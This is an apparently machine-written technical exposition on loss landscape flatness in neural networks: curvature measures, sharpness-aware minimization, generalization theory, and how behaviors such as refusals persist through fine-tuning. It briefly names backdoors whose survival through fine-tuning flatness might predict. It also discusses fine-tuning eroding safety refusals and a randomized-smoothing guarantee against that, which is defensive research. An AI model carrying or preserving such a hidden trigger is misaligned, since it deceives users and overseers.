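# Loss Landscape Flatness as a Predictor of Which Learned Behaviors Persist and Transfer

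## What flatness means and how it is measured

Loss landscape flatness describes how little a trained neural network's performance suffers when its weights change slightly. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Their number ranges from a few million in a small image classifier to billions in a large language model. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a given set of examples. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss.

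The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the model's weights, with the examples held fixed. With two weights, it would be a surface with hills and valleys. It can't be drawn for a billion weights, but the same picture is still useful. Training ends at a point where the loss is low, and the loss around that point may rise gently (a flat landscape) or steeply (a sharp one).

Flatness matters because a model's weights keep changing after the main training run. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, narrower dataset so that it answers questions, writes code or refuses dangerous requests. People who download the model may fine-tune it again for their own purposes. Each round adds a fine-tuning update (the weights after the round minus the weights before it), which moves the model to a new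 point on the loss landscape.

Researchers have credited flatness with predicting generalization, which is a network's performance on examples it never saw in training, and whether adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, also fool networks other than the one the attacker used. They have also suggested that flatness might predict forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training, and whether a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, survives fine-tuning. These claims do not all concern the same landscape or the same kind of flatness.

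The idea dates from the 1990s. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued that the weights at a sharp minimum need many decimal places, because a little rounding ruins the network, while rough values are enough at a flat minimum. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, and by the principle of minimum description length, a network that takes fewer bits is simpler and less likely to have fitted noise. Their earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, turned this into an algorithm that finds the largest box around the current weights that the error tolerance allows, and trains the network for both low error and a large box. In a toy classification task where noise made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable, ten ordinarily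 trained networks exceeded that floor by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten networks trained for large boxes exceeded it by at most 0.25.

Some recent work still measures the size of the region directly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that randomly drawn weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the neighborhood where a network behaves almost like Pythia 31M, a small language model. A related quantity, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast such a region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Most of the literature, though, measures curvature at a point.

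### Curvature

Write w for the weights, L for the loss and d for a small change to the weights. Taylor's theorem gives

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along each weight. H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per weight, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the middle term drops out and the change d adds about ½ dᵀHd to the loss. Nearly every argument that links flatness to later training starts from this expression.

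The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Moving a distance a along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λa² to the loss. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature.

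Two other measures start from actual moves of a chosen size ρ:

- Average-case sharpness is the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w), where δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each weight.
- Worst-case sharpness is the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all changes δ of length at most ρ.

For small ρ, both average-case and worst-case sharpness can be related to the Hessian. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that average-case sharpness tends to ½ρ² tr(H), and worst-case sharpness at a minimum tends to ½ρ² λ_max. Away from a minimum, the slope still cancels out of the average because random noise goes uphill as often as downhill. But the worst-case perturbation points uphill, so for small ρ worst-case sharpness is approximately ρ times the length of the gradient. A worst-case figure from a half-trained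 network may therefore measure slope rather than curvature.

In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the Hessian but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Adaptive sharpness removes this ambiguity by scaling the change to each weight by that weight's size. The choice of ρ also matters in practice. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalue as well as their finite-distance versions, because the two kinds of measure can differ substantially in what they explain.

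Nobody computes the full Hessian H of a large model, because for seven billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers instead compute its product with a chosen vector v, which is the derivative of gᵀv, where g is the gradient of the loss. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) report in *PyHessian* that one such product takes about as much computation as one backpropagation, the backward pass that computes a gradient. Two old methods use these products to estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace. Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length one and repeats, until the vector lines up with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in size. Hutchinson's method fills v with random entries of +1 and −1 and averages vᵀHv over several draws, which gives an unbiased estimate of the trace. Both methods remain standard. *Momentum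 Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses them with the same batches of data for every model so that the results are comparable.

Curvature is harder to measure in language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the fast attention code in modern training software usually lacks second derivatives, and that finding the top eigenvalue can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products. Most earlier studies stopped at around ten million weights. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, approximated the product of the Hessian and a vector v without second derivatives, by computing the gradient at w + εv and at w − εv and dividing the difference by 2ε. Each product takes two gradient passes. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one product over a batch of 64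 text sequences took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs.

They used this method on OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion weights and found large negative eigenvalues, which means that the loss curves downward in some directions. The run used only ten iterations and short text sequences from Wikipedia, so the result is only a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that a released model may not be at a minimum of whatever loss a researcher later tests. Negative eigenvalues also mean that the trace can be modest even when individual curvatures are large, because positive and negative ones cancel.

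The same paper tested a popular shortcut that treats each layer's curvature as independent of the other layers'. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the shortcut's products had a mean relative error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of only 0.31 to the true products. On a coding model with 1.3 billion weights, the similarity was close to zero.

Average-case sharpness is the simplest to estimate because it only requires adding noise to the weights and running repeated forward passes. Worst-case sharpness requires a search for the weight change that raises the loss most. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps of gradient ascent are typically enough for this search.

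### The direction of the update

A fine-tuning update moves the weights in one particular direction. The quantity that matters for it is the directional curvature,

κ(d) = dᵀHd / ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Put this into the second-order approximation and the added loss becomes ½‖d‖² κ(d), squared distance times half the directional curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use exactly this formula for forgetting, with the pretraining loss as L and the fine-tuning update as d. It needs just one Hessian-vector product. The catch is that one must already have d, and before fine-tuning nobody does.

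A model with two weights can illustrate how much the direction matters. The weights are at distances x and y from their trained values, and the model has two behaviors, each with its own loss.

| | Behavior A: ½(100x² + y²) | Behavior B: ½(10x² + 10y²) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 101 | 20 |
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 10 |
| Directional curvature along (0.01, 0.5) | 1.04 | 10 |
| Loss added by the update (0.01, 0.5) | 0.13 | 1.25 |
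| Directional curvature along (0.5, 0.01) | 99.96 | 10 |
| Loss added by the update (0.5, 0.01) | 12.5 | 1.25 |

For behavior A under the update (0.01, 0.5), the sum is ½(100 × 0.01² + 0.5²) = ½(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.13. B is much flatter than A by both trace and top eigenvalue, but this update harms B almost ten times as much because it runs almost entirely along A's one flat direction. If the update's two coordinates are swapped, A's loss rises by 12.5 and B's again rises by 1.25. Both updates have the same length, so distance does not explain these differences.

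Overall flatness is still informative here. If updates pointed in random directions, the expected directional curvature would be the trace divided by the number of weights, which is 50.5 for A and 10 for B, so B would be the safer choice. The top eigenvalue is an upper bound on the curvature in any direction. Fine-tuning updates are directed toward an objective, however, so the trace is a good guide only to the extent that they resemble random noise. Watts and colleagues add that the update depends on the model it starts from, so directional curvature is a property of the model and the fine-tuning run together.

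All of this also assumes that the update is small enough for the quadratic formula to hold. Watts and colleagues checked this on models of 60 million weights fine-tuned on computer code. The formula usually overestimated forgetting, so in those runs it worked as a rough upper bound. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) but less accurate at high ones, and its accuracy also fell with longer pretraining.

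In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the approximation more stringently. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens (pieces of text), saved a copy after every tenth of the run, and then continued training from each copy using a quadratic approximation in place of the true loss. From copies saved 90% of the way through, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for a further 8 to 10% of the training budget. From copies saved in the first half, it stayed that accurate for no more than 2% of the budget. This is encouraging for applying the formula to a finished model, although continued pretraining is a less demanding test than fine-tuning on new data.

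### The Fisher information matrix

The stand-in that Meterez and colleagues used was not quite the Hessian. They kept only the part of it that can never be negative, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and for a model with the usual −log p loss this is the same thing as the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

The average is over inputs x and outputs y sampled from the model itself. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the model's output distribution changes when the weights change. For a small update d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about ½ dᵀFd between the old and new distributions. The formula doesn't use correct answers, which makes the Fisher matrix convenient for behaviors that lack an answer key. But a large value only means that the outputs change, and they might change for the better.

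The full Fisher matrix is as big as the Hessian, so most users keep only its diagonal, one number per weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to compute the gradient of log p for each example, square it entry by entry and take the average. A common variant, the empirical Fisher, uses the labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the model. Popular optimizers such as Adam already keep a running average of squared gradients, and the paper proposes reusing it as an estimate of the diagonal, which takes almost no extra computation. In the two-behavior example, keeping only the diagonal would lose nothing, since neither loss has a term that mixes x and y. The losses of real networks have many such terms, and the failure of the layer-by-layer shortcut suggests that they are not small.

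### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flatness is good, one can train for it. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the method that most later experiments use, known as SAM. Ordinary training looks for weights with low loss. SAM looks for weights whose worst neighbor within a radius ρ has low loss:

minimize over w the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

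Solving the inner problem exactly would be far too slow, so each update makes do with two steps.

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights and climb a distance ρ straight uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that higher point, go back to w, and take an ordinary downhill step from w using the new gradient.

The new gradient is roughly g + ρHg/‖g‖. The extra term depends on curvature, though the algorithm never computes the Hessian H. Foret and colleagues suggest ρ = 0.05 as a default. They also dropped some second-order terms from the exact derivative to save time, and in an initial experiment, restoring them surprisingly made the results worse.

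Each SAM update needs two backpropagations, so SAM roughly doubles training compute. Watts and colleagues reduce the overhead to about 10% by using SAM only for the last tenth of pretraining. They also note, from earlier theory, that SAM with very small batches should reduce the trace, while SAM on the whole dataset tracks the top eigenvalue. Both differ from the curvature in the direction of a particular future update, so an experiment has to establish whether SAM lowers that too.

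### One model, many landscapes

A model's flatness depends on which loss is measured and on which examples, because changing either changes the Hessian. The same model's loss can be flat on mathematics and sharp on refusing harmful requests, in which case fine-tuning might damage the refusals and leave the mathematical ability intact. Measuring flatness on general web text therefore doesn't show how sharp the loss is on refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only models with the same architecture on the same data points.

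Kalra and colleagues measured the effect in OLMo-2 7B, an openly published language model. They began with a substitute for the top eigenvalue that takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. They scaled the upcoming training step up and down to find η, the smallest multiple that increases the loss, and called 2/η the critical sharpness. For plain gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, critical sharpness equals the directional curvature along the step. They then computed the step from one loss and looked for the smallest multiple that increased another.

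When the step came mostly from mathematics data, the loss landscape along it was about ten times sharper for web text than for the other tasks tested. As the share of web text in the data increased, the web-text landscape flattened. When the data was almost all web text, the landscapes for mathematics and a general-knowledge test were the sharp ones. The curves crossed at about 70% web text. The weights stayed fixed during these measurements, so all of the variation came from the choice of losses.

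The landscape over weights is also distinct from the landscape over inputs, which describes how the loss changes as the input changes and the weights stay fixed. Attackers make adversarial examples by following the slope of the loss with respect to the input. The mathematics is so similar that Andriushchenko and colleagues found their worst-case weight changes with a tool for making adversarial images. But a loss can be flat over one and sharp over the other. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature over the weight is then the input squared, and the curvature over the input is the weight squared. With a weight of 0.1 and an input of 10, the loss is sharp over the weight (100) and very flat over the input (0.01). Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so the weight landscape is the relevant one for forgetting and the survival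 of backdoors. The transfer of adversarial examples involves both landscapes, because the attacker changes the input to a network whose weights may be in a flat or sharp region.

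## What theory proves about flatness and generalization

The oldest claim for flatness is that it predicts generalization, and this claim also has the most theory behind it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) splits the usual explanation into two assumptions: flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, and gradient descent tends to end in large-volume minima, which are the flat ones. Two arguments support the first assumption, one based on description length and the other on a family of theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds.

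### Description length

A weight takes more bits to specify when the loss curves more sharply along it. Suppose changing one weight by a raises the loss by ½ha², where h is the curvature, and a rise of ε is acceptable. The weight can then be off by up to √(2ε/h). Quadrupling the curvature halves that margin, so the weight needs one more binary digit. Each weight therefore needs about ½ log₂ h bits, plus a constant that depends on ε.

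The total number of bits depends on the product of the curvatures across all the weights, whereas the trace is their sum. In the earlier two-weight example, behavior A had curvatures of 100 and 1, and behavior B had 10 and 10. A's trace is about five times B's, but both products are 100, so both behaviors take the same number of bits. The argument therefore supports volume as the measure of flatness, and only indirectly supports the trace or top eigenvalue that most experiments use. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each weight, as well as flat overall.

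Short descriptions matter because b bits can describe only 2^b networks. The fewer the candidates, the less likely one of them is to fit the training data by luck.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of networks with probability distributions over weights. Let P be a distribution chosen before anyone looks at the data, and let Q be any other distribution, which may depend on the data. Measure error on a scale from 0 to 1. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

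true error under Q ≤ training error under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

Both errors are averages over weights drawn from Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P.

Let Q be Gaussian noise of size ρ around the trained weights w, and let P be the same noise around zero. The training error under Q is the trained network's training error plus its average-case sharpness. The divergence is ‖w‖²/2ρ², so it shrinks as the noise grows. At a flat minimum, ρ can be larger, so the divergence can be small without much extra training error. The logarithmic term comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability and is usually minor. The 2n in the denominator makes the whole penalty shrink with more data.

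With 50,000 examples, keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires a divergence of at most about 1,000. If a network has a million weights of typical size s, then ‖w‖ is 1,000s and ρ must be at least 22s, so the network would have to keep working under noise at least 22 times as large as its weights. Better choices of P and Q help, but Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) note in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that the PAC-Bayes bounds for SAM depend on the number of weights and may be vacuous, meaning that they rule out nothing.

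The bound depends on the norm ‖w‖ as well as the sharpness, so it doesn't imply that the flatter of two networks will generalize better. And because it's only an upper bound, a sharp network can still generalize well.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build such sharp networks at will. A simple example is the network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If the network is fit to the single example x = 1, y = 1, with half the squared error as the loss, any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit perfectly and give the same function for every x. At these weights, the Hessian's diagonal entries are w₂² and w₁², so its trace is w₁² + w₂².

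| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Mean rise in loss, noise of 0.1 in each weight | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Mean rise in loss, noise of 10% of each weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second network is fifty times as sharp as the first but generalizes identically. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling can make the top eigenvalue and trace of any ReLU network's Hessian arbitrarily large, as long as the Hessian isn't zero. Volume can't distinguish minima either. The curve w₁w₂ = 1 is infinitely long, so the connected region of low loss around it has infinite volume, and the same holds for every minimum of such a network.

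Rescaling can make a good solution arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make a bad one. No point on the curve has a trace below 2, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂. The objection therefore leaves open whether the flattest solutions generalize.

Adaptive sharpness is the simplest reply. It gives both networks the same score, as the last row of the table shows. It also fits the PAC-Bayes argument better because, as Dinh and colleagues point out, the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas ordinary flatness does. But changes of coordinates other than rescaling can still alter adaptive sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that rescaling doesn't change, and adds that measures with this property can still differ in how well they track generalization. The surveys of trained networks examine whether any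 of them does so in practice.

### The local learning coefficient

A more thorough reply comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. Its measure is the local learning coefficient, usually written λ (this λ is not an eigenvalue). The definition takes three steps:

1. Around a minimum, collect the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum, and call their volume V(ε).
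2. Halve ε and note the factor by which the volume shrinks.
3. Repeat with ever smaller ε. The factor settles at 2^λ.

So, as Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning*, λ is the number of bits it takes to pick out weights with half the remaining excess loss. In an ordinary quadratic valley with d weights, the region's width shrinks in proportion to √ε in every direction, so its volume shrinks as ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. In the network above, moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 doesn't change the loss, and only the width of the band around the curve shrinks. λ is therefore ½ instead of 1, at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) show in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that λ stays the same under very general changes of coordinates.

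This robustness also means that λ can be the same for minima of very different sharpness. The losses ½x² and 50x² both have λ = ½, although the second is a hundred times as sharp as the first. Behaviors A and B from the earlier example both have λ = 1. Roughly speaking, λ measures how many directions the data constrains but not how tightly it constrains them, so it can't replace directional curvature for predicting how much damage a particular fine-tuning update will do.

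What λ does predict is which of two solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the log odds of solution A over solution B are

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, the first term cancels and the one with the lower λ is more probable. If their λ values differ by 2 and there are 1,000 examples, the odds in its favor are about a million to one. If its loss is 0.01 higher, the first term counts against it by 10 and the second favors it by 13.8, so it is still more probable. With 10,000 examples, those amounts become 100 and 18.4, and the more accurate solution is more probable.

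Networks learn by gradient descent, however, and Wang and Murfet say that its agreement with Bayesian odds is a hypothesis. They tested it on small transformers that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, since only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

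On the original data, 100 models averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, and most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added strings that raised λ for the nesting solution and barely changed it for the counting solution. All 100 retrained models learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. A second set of added strings was meant to raise λ for counting but lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%. Both changes in accuracy were in the direction predicted from the gap in λ. The results support the hypothesis but don't isolate λ as the cause, because the added strings may also have changed the course of training in other ways.

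Cullen and colleagues tracked λ during grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data early and generalizes only much later. They trained small networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, which is consistent with the network moving from a complicated solution to a simpler one. The Hessian's trace followed a similar path until the network generalized. After that, λ kept falling toward a plateau while the trace began to rise, so whether the network was still getting flatter depends on which measure is used.

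The formulas are less conclusive than the measurements. For 1,024 hidden units, the formula for the memorizing solution gives a λ of at most 27,136, and the generic formula for the generalizing solution gives 80,896, although the generalizing solution is expected to have the lower λ. The two values aren't really comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and the second assumes that no hidden unit is redundant.

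λ is also hard to estimate. The usual method moves the weights randomly near the minimum, with a pull back toward it, and measures the average rise in loss. Chen and Murfet (2025) argue in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that for language models such estimates are insensitive to the weaker statistical patterns in the data. An estimate on general text could therefore miss structure that matters only for rare inputs.

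### When the flattest solutions fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, took up the question that rescaling leaves open. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 strings of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, to predict the product of the first two numbers. They varied only the architecture, measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, and trained using SAM with a batch size of 1, which earlier theory links to a low trace.

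| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias, with simplified BatchNorm | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias, with simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

A bias sets the threshold above which a hidden unit becomes active. Without one, each unit responds to about half of all inputs. Wen and colleagues proved that a low Hessian trace then limits how complicated the network can be, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. Their proof for networks with BatchNorm, which divides each unit's activation by its typical size over the training set, requires a special condition on the training data, but SAM generalized even when the data didn't meet that condition.

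With a bias and no normalization, the network can memorize its training data. Each training input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, so it lies farther out in some direction than every other corner. If a hidden unit's weights point in that direction and its threshold is high enough, only that input activates it. A hundred such units reproduce the hundred training answers, and the network outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs.

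This useless network is also as flat as any solution can be. At zero training loss, the trace depends on two quantities for each example: the size of the active output weights and the size of the hidden activations. The correct answer fixes their product, so the trace is smallest when the two are balanced, just as w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (1, 1). Both the memorizing network and a network with four active units that computes the true rule can be balanced this way, which gives them the minimum trace of 4√31, or about 22.3. In the experiment, SAM found a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but SAM's solution generalized much worse.

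LayerNorm divides the activations for each input by their combined length. As with the plain network with a bias, the theory gives both a memorizing solution and a correct one with the lowest possible trace. Yet SAM generalized almost perfectly with LayerNorm, even when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights so that SAM couldn't reduce the trace by enlarging them.

The LayerNorm result is the most damaging to flatness as an explanation. If SAM worked only by favoring a low trace, it would not favor the correct solution over the memorizing one. Something else about the path that training takes must determine which solution it reaches. Another measure might still separate the two solutions. For example, the four-unit network does not use most of its weights, so its λ could well be lower, but Wen and colleagues' argument concerns only the trace.

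### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, give the most favorable recent theorem. They assume Gaussian inputs and a correct answer that depends on only a few directions in the input. For two-layer networks without a bias, they show that a natural class of bad solutions stays far from the minimum trace under any rescaling. With ReLU units, the gap is at least of order √n. If label noise is low enough, every solution with a trace within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes.

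With the 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units in the paper's experiments, the noise is low enough only if it is around 0.0006 or less, for labels of typical size one. Even with no noise, the flattest solution failed to generalize in the paper's test with ReLU units and one relevant direction.

Vardhan and colleagues attribute Wen and colleagues' counterexample to its discrete data and say that their own results extend to networks with a bias. The attribution is doubtful, because the memorizing construction needs only that no training input lie in the convex hull of the others. Vardhan and colleagues use as many Gaussian inputs as dimensions, and such inputs meet that condition with probability one. The two papers agree for networks without a bias, so it is safer to limit the theorem to those networks.

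Schliserman and colleagues show that flatness can fail to predict generalization even for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. In their construction, each example is a random string of zeros and ones, and a weight adds to the loss only when its digit is 1. With n training examples and about 2ⁿ weights, there is a good chance that some digit is 0 in every training example. Moving that digit's weight doesn't change the training loss but causes errors on half of all new examples. With a small adjustment to the loss, this bad solution is in a perfectly flat region, while a sharp solution to the same problem generalizes perfectly. They also prove that SAM can end at a sharp minimum and generalize worse than plain gradient descent.

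The researchers acknowledge that these are worst cases. Twenty examples would already require about a million weights, and the same problem also has flat solutions that generalize. The result rules out a theorem that derives generalization from flatness alone, but it provides little information about how often flat solutions fail to generalize in practice.

### Low norm against low sharpness

The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter when the norm is small and the minimum is flat. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) found that training often has to trade one for the other. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, the distance grows, so gradient descent can't settle there. In practice, the top eigenvalue tends to climb during training until it hovers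 around 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. Because 2/η falls as η rises, a higher learning rate forces a flatter solution.

Matveev and colleagues trained networks, mostly small ones on 5,000 images from the standard datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, across a wide range of learning rates η. Below a critical rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly changed. Above it, sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η and the norm grew. The solutions with the lowest norm never had the lowest test error. In some settings test error was lowest at intermediate rates, and in others it kept falling as the rate rose.

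They also prove, for a very simple model, that neither extreme need be best. Let the model predict w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, let the true rule be x₁ + x₂, and train on the single example x = (1, 4), y = 5. Three of the many perfect fits are:

| Solution | w₁², w₂² | Squared norm | Top eigenvalue | Mean squared error on new Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | 0, 1.25 | 1.25 | 80 | 1.06 |
| True rule | 1, 1 | 2 | 68 | 0 |
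| Lowest sharpness | 5, 0 | 5 | 20 | 17 |

The solution with the lowest norm puts all its weight on the larger input, while the flattest solution puts all its weight on the smaller one. The true rule lies between them, and the flattest solution is by far the worst. This is one example with one training point, but it shows why flatness might help up to some level and hurt beyond it.

### Flatness as compression

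Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, propose that flatness measures something other than generalization. The usual explanation for why flat minima generalize is that the loss on new data is the training loss shifted slightly, so a minimum in a wide valley still has low loss. Chen and colleagues see no principled reason to assume such a shift. If new data instead adds bumps to the loss, a flat minimum can have a larger gap between training and test loss than a sharp one.

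Their alternative starts from the first layer, where the weights W multiply the input x. Because the two enter as a product, a network whose output changes little with W must also change little with x:

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

At zero training loss under squared error, the trace is the average squared gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, so a low trace limits the right-hand side. Small differences between inputs then shrink as they pass through the network, which Chen and colleagues call compression. Because of the factor ‖W‖/‖x‖, a loss can still be sharp with respect to the weights and flat with respect to the inputs, as in the earlier example with a weight of 0.1 and an input of 10.

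Sharpness correlated with compression, as expected, in several kinds of network, including 181 pretrained vision transformers. This would explain the mixed evidence linking flatness to generalization, since compression helps when it discards noise and hurts when it discards information the task needs.

They computed sharpness from squared error for those transformers, which had been trained with the −log p loss. They warn that under −log p, networks with large weights can look flat and still generalize poorly. For a yes-or-no prediction, the loss's curvature with respect to the network's raw score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 at 90% confidence to 0.001 at 99.9%. Language models are trained on the same kind of loss, so a low Hessian trace may partly reflect confident predictions.

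## What theory proves about flatness and later training

Persistence is the degree to which a behavior survives later training that doesn't aim to keep it. Generalization depends only on the function a network computes, but persistence also depends on which weights compute that function, because later training changes the weights. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore lose a behavior at very different speeds.

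The small network from the rescaling objection, f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x), outputs 1 at x = 1 under both of its equivalent settings, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Suppose fine-tuning pushes that output toward 0, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is (w₂, w₁), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the output by about η(w₁² + w₂²). The sum w₁² + w₂² is the trace of the Hessian, which is 2 for the flat network and 100.01 for the sharp one, so the sharp network loses the behavior about fifty times as fast. With η = 0.001, one step takes the flat network's output from 1 to 0.998 and the sharp network's to 0.900.

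So rescaling makes flatness a less reliable predictor of generalization, but not of persistence. Adaptive sharpness and the local learning coefficient give the original and rescaled networks the same score. That helps when predicting generalization, but it hides the difference in how well the two networks' behaviors persist through later training.

The size of the difference depends on how the optimizer turns a gradient into a step:

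| One small step | Drop in output at (1, 1) | Drop in output at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with learning rate η | 2η | 100.01η |
| Gradient step of total length η | 1.4η | 10η |
| Adam's first step, which moves every weight by η | 2η | 10.1η |
| Every weight shrinks by a fraction η of its size | 2η | 2η |

The ordinary trace is the right measure for the first rule, and adaptive sharpness would be the right one for the last. Most language model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, whose update rule falls between those two.

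In this example, the new training works directly against the behavior. Fine-tuning usually has another goal, and any damage to a model's refusals is a side effect. Two theories address how large this damage can be. One bounds it by the length of the update, and the other tracks the update's direction.

### A guarantee from random noise

It's easy to test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after random noise is added to its weights. Randomized smoothing turns the result into a guarantee about every weight update of a given length, including updates that don't resemble noise.

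Let S(w) be a safety score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The smoothed score S_σ(w) is the average of S over copies of the model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each weight. For every update d,

S_σ(w + d) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S_σ(w)) − ‖d‖/σ )

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose the noisy copies around w score 0.9 on average. The proof finds the landscape that keeps this average but gives the copies around w + d the lowest possible average score. That landscape has zeros where copies around w + d are most common relative to copies around w. For Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two densities depends only on how far a point lies along d, so the worst landscape has a flat boundary perpendicular to d, with a score of 1 on the side nearer w and 0 beyond it. Since 90%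 of a normal distribution lies less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, the boundary is 1.28σ from w. The update moves the center a distance ‖d‖ toward the boundary, so the new average is Φ(1.28 − ‖d‖/σ).

With noise of σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of 0.9, the guarantee falls to Φ(0.28), or about 0.61, if the weights move a total distance of 0.003. It falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.0038.

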